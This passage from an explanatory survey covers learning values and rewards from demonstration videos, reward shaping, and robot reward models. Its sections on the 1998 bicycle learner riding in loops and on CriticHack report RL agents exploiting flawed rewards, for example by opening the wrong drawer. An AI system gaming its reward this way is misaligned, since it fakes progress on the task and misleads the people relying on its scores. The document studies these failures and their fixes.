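If A is positive, the step looks like something a person with that goal would do, and it gets the larger weight. Ghosh and colleagues pretrained a network on a million frames of a simulated ant moving around a maze, then trained a controller on 250,000 steps with actions and rewards. In one medium-sized maze, the controller scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 without pretraining and 0.75 when the pretraining data also included actions and rewards. This shows that the pretrained network contains useful features, but not that its values are correct.

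*ROVE* is a recent example on a real robot. When a humanoid is about to fail, a person takes over by remote control, often hesitating or fumbling before recovering. After Monte Carlo pretraining, *ROVE* switches to expectile regression with bootstrapped targets, because an average over fumbles and failures would undervalue states from which a good recovery is possible. It uses hand-designed rewards, mainly −1 per step plus a penalty for failure. Over three rounds of training, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45.0% to 80.0%, but that gain reflects the whole system. The direct evidence that the optimistic backup gives better values than Monte Carlo is a plot of one recording, in which the optimistic values fell more clearly when the robot made a mistake.

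### When luck looks like skill

Now suppose that F is a lottery with only one action, which sends the walker down the short branch one time in ten and down the long branch otherwise. The recordings contain the same states in the same proportions as before. But nobody can choose the short branch any more, so the optimal value of F is 0.559 and the learner should go to W.

| Backup | V(F) | Step from X | If the walker picks the branch | If chance picks the branch |
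|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo or TD(0) | 0.559 | to W | wrong | right |
| Latent actions or Q(s,s′) | 0.81 | to F | right | wrong |
| Expectile with τ = 0.99 | 0.787 | to F | right | wrong |

Expectile regression gives extra weight to the walkers who finished quickly, whether they chose well or got lucky. Latent actions lead to the same error because the lucky outcome gets its own label, which Q-learning then treats as something the learner can choose. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) use the same optimistic regression in *HIQL* and acknowledge that it implicitly assumes "all noise is controllable". Edwards and colleagues describe what Q(s,s′) learns in a random world as the "best possible scenario value".

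No algorithm can fix this from the same recordings. Chang and colleagues prove it with two small worlds that have the same three states and the same possible transitions. In the first, an action always leads from the starting state straight to the goal. In the second, that action reaches the goal only 10% of the time and otherwise leads to a state one step short of it. They count the reward on arrival, so the starting state's optimal value is 1 in the first world and 0.91 in the second. A method that computes values only from a list of possible transitions must give the same answer for both worlds, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

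Real recordings also show how often each transition occurs, but Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that with a single demonstrator even the exact frequencies are not enough in general. Schur's example is a video of a television that keeps changing channels. The television could be broken, or somebody off camera could be using the remote control.

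Recorded actions would make it possible to separate luck from choice. Kostrikov and colleagues first fit Q(s,a) with an ordinary average, which evens out good and bad luck for each action, and then apply the optimistic regression across actions. The lottery has one action, with a value of 0.559, so the optimistic regression leaves that value unchanged. The real fork has two actions, and V(F) is still 0.787 for τ = 0.99.

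Recorded actions are not enough if a method doesn't average over outcomes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study methods that look up which actions preceded a high return and repeat them. In their gambling example, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1. A policy that copies whatever actions preceded a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

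The harm luck does depends on where it occurs. Chang and colleagues added randomness to their grid by having the environment sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. Latent Action Q-learning increasingly overestimated the values, but evenly across the grid, so the order of the states stayed mostly intact. Stepping to the best neighbour was still the correct move even when the environment repeated actions 95% of the time. The lottery, by contrast, is harmful because F depends on luck and W does not. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the bias was not a major problem in their experiments.

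Video adds another kind of randomness, because much of what changes between two frames has nothing to do with the demonstrator. In Freeway, the traffic is so regular that the prediction network reproduced the cars perfectly even with a single label, so the labels could describe the player instead. Most footage is less predictable. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues warn in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) that latent actions may capture irrelevant noise instead of what the demonstrator controls.

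In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified linear model that the best-fitting latent actions always contain some of this noise if it affects every part of the observation. They also tested an existing latent-action model on robot recordings. They inferred the latent action using a next frame that showed a different robot making the same movement, then had the model predict the next frame for the original robot. The prediction looked more like the other robot, because the latent action had carried over the appearance of the next frame along with the movement. When there are only a few labels, using some to distinguish backgrounds can leave different actions with the same label, which violates the refinement condition.

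It may help to know who made each recording. If two viewers have identical televisions and one television changes channel far more often, the difference must come from what the viewers do. Schur proves that one can recover the actions' effects, though not their names, if the demonstrators' habits differ enough. The proof also assumes that the number of actions is known, that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, and that a demonstrator's identity affects what happens next only through the action. At the fork, if a few walkers nearly always took the short branch and the rest did not, that would show it was a choice. If every walker took it one time in ten, they could share a habit, or the branch could be decided by chance.

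## How can a learner act on values it got by watching?

A value function ranks states, but it doesn't name an action. A learner that knows where each action leads can use *one-step look-ahead*, which means picking the action with the highest

Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

At C in the corridor, that is stepping right, because D has a higher value than B or C.

This works even when the values aren't optimal. The coin-tosser's values also rise from A to E, so a learner that looks ahead with them always steps right and finishes sooner than the coin-tosser did. More generally, if the values are exactly the demonstrator's and the learner has the same actions, one-step look-ahead never does worse than the demonstrator. The learner can still miss the best route. For example, it avoids the fork F because most demonstrators took the long branch there.

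Chang and colleagues guided their controllers in the simulated building this way, using a model that predicted where each controller would take the agent. A learner without such a model has to find out what its actions do by trying them.

### Using the values as targets

Edwards and Isbell propose two ways of combining the learned values with trial and error. One of them changes the target in Q-learning, which is normally r + γ · max Q(s′,a′). The second term is the learner's own estimate, so the target moves whenever the estimate does. For optimal values, max Q(s′,a′) equals V(s′), and Edwards and Isbell therefore put the learned V(s′) in its place. They also replace r with the surrogate reward, which is 0 everywhere before the goal. The target becomes

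y = γV(s′)

Suppose all action values start at 0 and each update copies its target in full. With a reward only at E, ordinary Q-learning changes no values until the learner reaches E. The first success changes only Q(D, right), the second changes Q(C, right), and Q(A, right) doesn't change until the fourth. With the target γV(s′), the learner only has to try each action once in each state. Stepping right from C sets Q(C, right) to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if the learner has never reached E. As in one-step look-ahead, the learner rates an action by the value of the state it leads to, but it finds that state by trying the action instead of using a model.

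The drawback is that the learner's experience cannot correct V. Suppose the network wrongly gives B a value of 0.95. At B, the target is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for staying and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for stepping right, so the learner stays at B forever. Edwards and Isbell warn of this kind of trap. Such errors are most likely in states that no demonstration covered.

### Why the values can't serve as rewards

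The value V already includes the future reward at the goal, so using V as the reward at every step of reinforcement learning counts the goal reward many times.

Suppose the learner is at D and receives V(s′) for each state it enters. Entering E earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back to C, forward to D, and so on forever earns

0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.81 + 0.9³ × 0.9 + … ≈ 8.5

Standing still at D earns 9, which is even more. The better the learner is at collecting reward, the more reliably it will avoid finishing the task.

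Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early attempts like this rewarded a learner for entering a good area without penalising it for leaving.

### Paying for changes in value

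*Potential-based shaping* adds that penalty. For each step from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

F = γV(s′) − V(s)

The step from C to D earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step back earns −0.171. With the corridor's optimal values, every step towards E earns exactly 0 and every other choice earns a negative reward. At C, stepping right earns 0, staying put earns −0.081 and stepping left earns −0.154. The learner can therefore tell which action is best from the next reward, even if E is far away.

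To see what a whole walk earns, write out the discounted shaping rewards for its first three steps:

- Step 1: γV(s₁) − V(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

The positive term of each step cancels the negative term of the next. This is called *telescoping*, and after N steps only the two ends are left:

total = γᴺV(s_N) − V(s₀)

A walk from A to E in 4 steps earns 0.9⁴ × 1 − 0.656 = 0. Two wasted steps lower the total to 0.9⁶ − 0.656 = −0.125. If the walk never ends, the first term goes to 0 and the total is −0.656. The loop between D and C, which earned about 8.5 when V was the reward, now earns −0.9.

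Only the first term depends on what the learner does, because V(s₀) is fixed before it moves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding shaping of this form to a task's own reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates their theorem and its converse, which is that no other bonus computed from single steps leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every task. Any bounded function of the state can serve as the *potential*, the quantity whose changes the learner is rewarded for, so a badly wrong V can slow learning down but can't change the best policy.

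Chang and colleagues leave out the γ and add V(s′) − V(s) to the task reward. This equals the correct shaping term plus (1 − γ)V(s′), so with γ = 0.9 the learner receives an extra reward of a tenth of V(s′) at every step. In the corridor, this extra reward is too small to keep the learner from finishing, but the theorem no longer applies.

### What to do with the last state

The theorem has a condition that may not hold when an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each state's potential in the next step. When an episode ends, there is no next step, so the learner keeps the last state's potential. This can change which ending is best.

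Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the total reward is 100 + 9 = 109 for the first ending and 900 for the second. To fix this, Grześ sets the potential to 0 in whichever state an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts the episode off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

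Following this advice without a task reward would remove the incentive. The table shows the total reward for four walks from A. In the last column, reaching E gives a task reward of 1 in addition to the shaping reward.

| Walk from A | Last state keeps its value, no task reward | Last value set to 0, no task reward | Last value set to 0, task reward at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches E in 4 steps | 0 | −0.656 | 0 |
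| Reaches E in 6 steps | −0.125 | −0.656 | −0.125 |
| Cut off at D after 10 steps | −0.342 | −0.656 | −0.656 |
| Goes on forever without reaching E | −0.656 | −0.656 | −0.656 |

Every walk in the middle column gets the same return, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them. Without a task reward, the only incentive is the value that the last state keeps.

For walks that reach E, the first and last columns agree. Keeping a value of 1 at the goal has the same effect as setting it to 0 and giving the surrogate reward there. A learner that watched videos and has no other reward must therefore keep the final value, and it then pursues the surrogate reward rather than an independently given task. If there is a true task reward, the final value should be 0. Bahrpeyma notes that a learned potential won't necessarily be 0 at the end, so it has to be set to 0 there. Edwards and Isbell train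 their network to output 1 at the goal, so the correction would be large.

When the last value is set to 0, the walk that stops at D earns no more than a walk that stayed at A, even though it came close to the goal. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that a learner can't judge its distance to the goal from such returns. They keep the final potential, instead of setting it to 0, for a first learner that decides where to explore. They then train a second learner on the same experience using only the task reward, and prove that it still converges to the best policy even though the first may end up with a distorted one.

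Shaping tolerates errors in V better than the fixed target γV(s′) does. With the network that wrongly gives B a value of 0.95, staying at B forever earns −0.95 in shaping reward, while walking from B to E earns 0.9³ − 0.95 = −0.221. A learner that takes later rewards into account will therefore leave B, even though the first step out earns less than one step of staying put (−0.221 against −0.095). At the fork, a shaped learner with enough exploration can discover the short branch and come to prefer F, whereas a learner using the fixed target goes to W however much experience it collects.

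Shaping is not guaranteed to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem concerns the best policy, not the time it takes to find it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, although the results depended less on the size of the shaping rewards.

### The CoinRun experiment

Edwards and Isbell tested both of their methods in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin. For demonstrations, they recorded 1,000 episodes of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for 2.5 million steps. They learned values from the recorded states alone, then trained new agents on easy levels that the demonstrations didn't include.

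On average over five runs, both methods learned significantly faster than standard reinforcement learning from the sparse reward. The speedup is better evidence than the rising curves on pouring videos, because an agent benefits from the values only if they help it choose actions. It also shows that the values carried over to new levels.

This comparison doesn't show whether values are a better use of the demonstrations than other imitation methods, because the baseline agent had no access to the demonstrations. The speed-up also excludes the 2.5 million steps it took to produce the demonstrator. Edwards and Isbell mention a different unseen level for each method, so the methods may not all have played the same levels. With only five runs, a few easy levels could make a noticeable difference.

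It is also unclear what reward the shaped agent received. Edwards and Isbell write it as γV(s′) − V(s), with no term for the task reward. But they cite Ng, Harada and Russell, whose theorem is about adding shaping to a task reward. If they used the formula as written, the agent learned without reward from the game, and its incentive to reach the coin came from the value kept at the end. If they added the game's reward, the experiment supports the weaker claim that watching can speed up ordinary reinforcement learning.

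They suggest that both methods did well because replacing the bootstrapped target essentially initialises the action values, which is known to be equivalent to shaping. Wiewiora (2003) showed this equivalence in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learners that have the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but starts with each state's potential added to that state's initial action values. In the corridor, all three actions at C would start 0.81 higher.

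The proof is by induction on the updates. The shaping reward adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the shaped learner's target. In the other learner, the same two terms come from the initial values of s′ and s. If both learners' action values have changed by the same amounts so far, the next update also changes them equally. The two sets of action values therefore always differ by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so the learners behave identically.

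This explains why shaping works like a head start, but it doesn't cover the fixed target γV(s′). Both of Wiewiora's learners keep bootstrapping, so experience gradually overwrites their initial values, whereas the target never changes. The two methods can lead to opposite behaviour, as the learner stuck at B shows. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence holds for tables of values and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, which an agent learning from images needs.

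A simpler explanation for the speed-up is that both methods give the agent useful information at every step instead of only at the coin. Removing bootstrapping, the abstract's explanation, can't be the whole reason, because the shaped agent also learned faster while still bootstrapping.

### Noticing when progress stops

Values can also help a robot that already has a policy. In *To Err is Robotic* (2024), Du and colleagues train a policy to imitate demonstrations that include recorded actions, and train a value function on the same demonstrations. They use the value function to check whether the robot is progressing as fast as the demonstrators did, not to choose actions.

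Their values are counts of the steps left, with a minus sign, so a walker that goes from A to C in two steps raises its value from −4 to −2, which is exactly on schedule. If it is still at A after two steps, its value hasn't risen at all. In general, the robot is behind schedule over the last k steps if

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) − k < 0

This is the telescoping sum again, with no discounting and a reward of −1 per step. Du and colleagues generally look back 20 steps, or one second. Their network outputs a probability distribution over degrees of completion, and the robot retries only if its progress is too slow even when estimated at two standard deviations above the mean. To retry, it pulls back its arm, samples several movements from its policy, and chooses the one that stays furthest from the positions where it failed before.

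In grasping tests, retrying raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot arm. The simulation tests used 100 trials for each of three training runs, and the real-arm tests used 20 trials per condition.

Some of that gain could come from having more attempts, so Du and colleagues also tested a robot that retried at regular intervals. When lifting simulated objects, it took 206 steps on average, no better than the original policy's 205 (failures counted as the maximum number of steps). Retrying when the value fell behind took 174 steps, and also avoiding earlier failures reduced this to 162. This is good evidence that the values help the robot decide when to give up on an attempt.

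The method can't teach the robot a strategy that its policy doesn't already contain. It also requires a safe way for the robot to try again, which is easy when the robot has failed to pick up a toy but harder when it has spilled a drink.

### Choosing which recorded actions to copy

A learner may also have recordings of its own earlier behaviour, complete with actions but of poor quality. Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Value from Observations*, use values to carry knowledge from expert demonstrations without actions to this *background data*. The learner copies actions from the background data, giving each one the weight

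exp((r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how selective the copying is. When r is 0, the expression in the inner brackets is the shaping reward.

Suppose the background data contain equal numbers of left steps, right steps and pauses at C. With the corridor's values and λ = 0.05, stepping right gets a weight of 1, pausing 0.198 and stepping left 0.046. The trained policy then steps right about 80% of the time, although the background walker did so only a third of the time. The learner needs no expert actions for this and doesn't have to try anything new.

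Bloesch and colleagues don't assume that demonstrations end at the goal. In the simpler version of their method, every expert step gets a reward of 1 and every background step gets 0. They learn V with TD(0) on a mixture of expert and background data, so a state's value measures how much of the discounted future is likely to be spent where the experts went. These values don't necessarily rise towards the goal. In the other version, the reward is a classifier's score of how expert-like each state is.

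They produced background data of varying quality by training policies on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and recording 1,000 episodes from each. On two of four simulated walking and running tasks, both versions came close to a reference method that used the true rewards. The classifier version also matched the reference on a third task, but every method did poorly on the fourth. Results for simulated robot arms were more mixed. The simpler version, using camera images as input, improved somewhat on the background data in one of three arm tasks.

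The learner also generated its own background data over 20 rounds, collecting 1,000 new episodes in each. On the walking and running tasks, the simpler version performed about as well as the reference that used true rewards, even though it started from poor behaviour.

The method did worse than plain behaviour cloning when the background data were a mixture of expert and random episodes. Bloesch and colleagues think the learned values differed too little between good and bad actions at the points where the two kinds of episode diverge. A smaller λ would magnify the differences, but it made training unstable. The demonstrator and the learner had the same body in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether the method would work with videos of people.

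## Can the values be trusted in states no demonstrator visited?

Suppose the corridor has a side room, R, which opens off D and looks almost exactly like E. No demonstrator went in. The training loss adds up errors over recorded states only, so a network that outputs 0 for R fits the demonstrations as well as one that outputs 1. Because R looks like E, the network will probably output a value close to 1. The correct value is 0.81 if the walker can step back to D and go on to E, and 0 if the door locks behind the walker.

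Nothing in the recordings lowers the value of R. The lowest target in the corridor is 0.656, for the starting state, so the network is never trained on an example of a really bad state. The learner makes this worse by heading for the highest values, so a single overestimate among a thousand unfamiliar states is enough to send it to the wrong state. Edwards and Isbell rely on their network to generalise to unseen mazes, and the same generalisation gives R its high value.

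Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) point out in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* that recording the actions as well doesn't solve this. Suppose a Q function ignores the action, so that at C it gives 0.81 to stepping right, staying put and stepping left. The demonstrator only ever stepped right at C, and 0.81 is the correct value for that, so the function fits the data perfectly but is useless for choosing an action. The same problem can arise whenever the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. In states the demonstrator never reaches, the demonstrator's value isn't even well defined, because any behaviour there would be consistent with the recordings.

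### Values that fall with distance from the demonstrations

The remedy of Luo and colleagues is to make unfamiliar states worth less than the familiar states beside them. They reason that if a nearby state were better, the demonstrators would probably have gone there. For a state s that no demonstrator visited, they want

V(s) = V(s*) − λ‖s − s*‖

where s* is the closest demonstrated state, ‖s − s*‖ is the distance to it, and λ is a positive number that sets how steeply the values fall. Their reward is −1 per step without discounting, so C is worth −2 and D is worth −1. If the demonstrators kept to the middle of the corridor and λ is 2 per metre, a point half a metre to the side of C is worth −3. A learner that has drifted sideways therefore has a reason to return to the middle.

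The training loss has two parts. The first is the TD(0) error on the recorded steps, which keeps the values accurate where there are data. The second uses *negative samples*. It takes a recorded state s, adds random noise to get a nearby state s̃, and penalises

(V̄(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖ − V(s̃))²

where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The method treats s as the closest demonstrated state to s̃. This is reasonable when the demonstrations fill only a thin slice of a space with many dimensions, since random noise then nearly always points away from the slice.

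To choose an action, the learner starts with the one that behaviour cloning suggests, tries small variations of it in a learned dynamics model, and picks the action whose predicted next state has the highest value. The method therefore needs recorded actions. It penalises unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions, because recovering from a mistake often takes an action that no demonstrator needed.

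Luo and colleagues prove that this policy stays within a small distance of the demonstrated states and gets close to the goal in at most about twice as many steps as the demonstrator took. The proof assumes that the cloned policy is nearly right on demonstrated states, that the model is accurate around them, and that values and dynamics change smoothly. It also assumes that from any state near the demonstrations some action leads back towards them, so it doesn't cover environments where a small mistake can't be corrected, such as those with cliffs or doors that lock.

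The experiments used simulated robot arms, with 100 or 200 successful demonstrations per task. The table shows average success rates over 10 training runs.

| Method | Pick and place, 100 | Pick and place, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 66.8% | 82.0% | 37.3% | 51.3% |
| Full method | 75.7% | 84.0% | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| Without negative samples | 48.5% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 38.7% |
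| Without the cloned policy | 28.5% | 43.6% | 14.3% | 24.9% |

The third row shows that without negative samples, the robot did worse by following the values than by copying the demonstrator, so false values near the demonstrations hurt performance. With negative samples, the method does modestly better than cloning, and the improvement is smaller with more demonstrations. The last row shows that the method depends heavily on the cloned policy.

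The value at R also depends on how one measures distance. R is well away from E in floor coordinates, so its value would fall, but in pixels it is right next to E and would lose almost nothing. Luo and colleagues used the positions of the arm, gripper and block, and chose by hand which of them to perturb in each task. They acknowledge that adding random noise may make no sense for camera images.

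### Ranking frames and penalising unfamiliar ones

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, work from video without actions. They replace counting with *ranking*, training a network to tell which of two frames from the same demonstration came later. The network gives each frame a score u, and the predicted probability that frame i comes after frame j is

exp(u(sᵢ)) / (exp(u(sᵢ)) + exp(u(sⱼ)))

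D comes after B whether the walker took two steps or twenty, so slow demonstrators don't distort the labels, and there is no discount factor to choose. Yang and colleagues turn the score into a measure of progress by setting the first frame's score to 0 and computing p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))), the probability that s is further along than the start.

They assume that demonstrations are optimal and make steady progress, so that the optimal value rises at every step. They derive this rise from a true reward that is positive in every state, but it doesn't follow. As noted earlier, rewards of 0.1 at A to D and 1 at E give all five states the same value. They need to assume the rise directly, much as Edwards and Isbell do.

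Ranking has the same problem with R as counting. Yang and colleagues show this using 20 demonstrations in a maze with two walls, where the ranking network gave high scores to regions no demonstrator had entered. Moving greedily towards higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal.

They therefore add a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to distinguish the demonstrators' frames from the learner's own. Its output D(s) is the estimated probability that a frame came from a demonstrator, and the reward becomes

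log p(s) + α · log(D(s) / (1 − D(s)))

where α sets the strength of the second term. Suppose p is 0.95 in the side room and α is 1. At first the classifier can't tell the frames apart, so D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.05. As the learner spends time in R, the classifier picks up on whatever distinguishes it from E. Once D has fallen to 0.05, the reward is −3.0. In effect the learner supplies its own negative samples, from exactly the places where it exploits the ranking. If R and E looked identical, the classifier would be no help.

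On eight simulated arm tasks, *Rank2Reward* clearly beat the other methods on four, but a competitor did better on pushing and on opening a door. On a real arm, it learned six tasks, each in under two hours of practice. GAIL, an older method that uses a classifier without ranking, failed on three of the six. In a sweeping task, GAIL left 60% of the objects on the table, while *Rank2Reward* left none. This comparison shows what ranking adds to the classifier, but not how well ranking would work without it.

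The classifier is also the method's weak point because it is sensitive to background changes, its training can be unstable, and it has to keep training alongside the policy. It can penalise a shortcut simply because no demonstrator took it.

More recent methods address the same problem. *ProgAgent* (2026) pushes predictions on non-expert recordings towards zero progress and high uncertainty. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) estimates progress forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, and gives the result less weight where the two estimates differ. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's view with one successful demonstration and gives no reward when the match is uncertain.

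### Making failures out of successes

Another approach is to create bad examples. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict, from the video so far and a written instruction, how much of a task is complete. Each frame's label is the fraction of the original video that has passed. Some videos are played forwards to a random point and then backwards, with each frame keeping its label. Rewinding the corridor video at D gives A, B, C, D, C, B, with labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the video is rewound just after a robot grasps a cup, the robot looks as if it dropped the cup. The model also learns to output 0 when the instruction belongs to a different video.

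The researchers tested how well the scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks. The scores' rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. With these rewards, a simulated arm reached a 79% success rate on eight new tasks, about twice that of the best competing method. An hour of practice on a real two-armed robot raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person told the robot when it had succeeded, so the robot didn't rely on the learned rewards alone.

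Rewinding teaches the model that progress can be lost, but it adds no new states, so R doesn't appear in any rewound video of the corridor. Liang and colleagues also note that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forwards in time. Among other synthetic negatives, cutting a video short teaches a model to give partial credit, and pairing one with the wrong instruction teaches it to tell tasks apart, but neither shows the right action applied to the wrong object.

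### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from Luo, Xu and Ma, studied that case in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one. They trained its policy against Robometer, a large reward model that scores videos of robots, and kept Robometer frozen. Robometer's training data include failed attempts, so this is a harder test of such models than testing a model trained only on successes would be.

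The first row of the table gives the rates before training, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B (another reward model) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Three policies trained against Robometer, with 40 trials each, did so 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for three trained on the simulator's record of success.

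The common check of whether success rises during training would have missed this, because success did rise. So would the common check of whether the reward model separates successes from failures. The model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are obvious ones in which little happens.

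*CriticHack* explains the result with a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The policy multiplies each execution's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every execution scored its group's average, β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even when successes have the highest average reward.

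This suggests checking before training whether wrong-object failures score higher than the executions they could replace, by running the original policy and labeling the outcomes. Predictions based on this check were right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and the rate fell to 0.

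They also found a fix, which is to put the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their original places after each execution, re-render the images and score those instead. An open upper drawer then adds nothing to the score. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix needs no labels, but it requires a simulator during training.

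### The case for recording failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should collect and share far more examples of bad robot behaviour. They used videos of real robots to test how often three reward models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better. The models agreed with people 72–77% of the time on picking and placing and 52–62% of the time on tool use; guessing would give 50%. All three models gave high rewards to a video in which a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid.

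They then gave examples of failure to one of the models, a general vision-language model prompted to estimate progress. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. These results support their case, although they tested prompting rather than training.

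One objection is that such models have already seen countless accidents online. Tian and colleagues reply that those examples don't show which robot behaviours people would reject. Another objection is that cameras miss forces and touch, but the human judges managed without that information. A third is that models should estimate their own uncertainty instead, but Tian and colleagues answer that false positives are very hard to calibrate using only positive examples.

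Failures are hard to collect because robots run in real time, can break things and need somebody to reset the scene. Many datasets also omit the failures that do occur, so keeping them would be an easy first step.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four ways of collecting examples of failure. Guiding the robot arm through a mistake by hand, putting the objects back and replaying the movement on camera takes the most effort. Recording a policy's own attempts takes roughly half as much. Filming a person making the mistake needs no robot, and a simulator can generate and label failures with almost no further effort once somebody has built the scene.

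They used each kind of failure to adapt Robometer, then trained a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest success rate, but the kinds that were easier to collect came close. With only 20 trials per task and condition, small differences between the adapted versions mean little. The clearest evidence for adaptation came from stacking cups. The original Robometer gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, and training with it lowered success from 45% to 5%.

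Five hand-guided recordings per task, or ten of any other kind, were enough. But adapting Robometer on twenty recordings of the policy's own attempts made it worse at scoring held-out videos than it was with no adaptation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so they can't tell whether the extra failed attempts or the extra training caused the decline.

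## What goes wrong when a demonstration does not end at the goal?

Edwards and Isbell chose tasks with a clear target state, such as a full glass or the coin at the end of a game level. In 2019 a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, called their method a clear and easily implemented heuristic, but worried that it "may have trouble with videos that don't match its goal-directed assumption", without saying which videos those are. Some such videos make the learned values too low but keep the states in the right order, while others give a failure the same value as the goal.

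### Recordings that run on

If the walker reaches E and stands still until the camera stops, the earlier states look too far from the goal but keep their order. The errors are worse if the walker leaves E. Suppose it walks back to C, giving A, B, C, D, E, D, C. The last frame shows C, so C gets a target of 1 there and 0.656 on the way to E. The table shows the average target for each state in this walk and in one where the walker goes all the way back to A.

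| Recording | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at E | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Continues back to C | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.815 | 0.81 |
| Continues back to A | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.660 | 0.656 |

A learner that looks one step ahead using the values in the second row moves from A to C and stops there, two steps short of the goal. If it uses the values in the third row, it never leaves A.

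The goal comes last in the third row because of how discounting works. A state k steps from E occurs once on the way out and once on the way back, so its average target is

(γ^(4+k) + γ^(4−k)) / 2

This is smallest at the goal, where k = 0. For every other state, the return visit raises the average by more than the outward visit lowers it.

An operator who moves a robot arm back to its resting position after every task would produce recordings that don't end at the goal. Huang and colleagues note that robot recordings may include motion after completion and that raw recordings often don't end when the task is done.

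Recordings that stop on time can correct some of the errors. If half the recordings stop at E and half continue back to C, the training loop of Edwards and Isbell gives C about 0.821, D 0.850 and E 0.921, so the order is correct again. This doesn't help if every operator habitually continues past E, or if the learner backs up the best recorded outcome, as the methods designed to outperform the demonstrator do. With such a backup, one recording that ends at C is enough to give C a value of 1, however many others end at E.

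Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, tested an extreme case on real recordings. They trained a network to estimate how much of a task a robot had completed, using the fraction of the recording that had passed as the label. This worked normally on a short task in which a two-armed robot takes drinks. They then appended a reversed copy to each recording, so that the robot seemed to complete the task and then undo it. Every scene now appeared twice, with labels that added up to 1. After training on these recordings, the network's predictions showed no correlation with the labels, even though its inputs included the step number, which would have distinguished the two occurrences.

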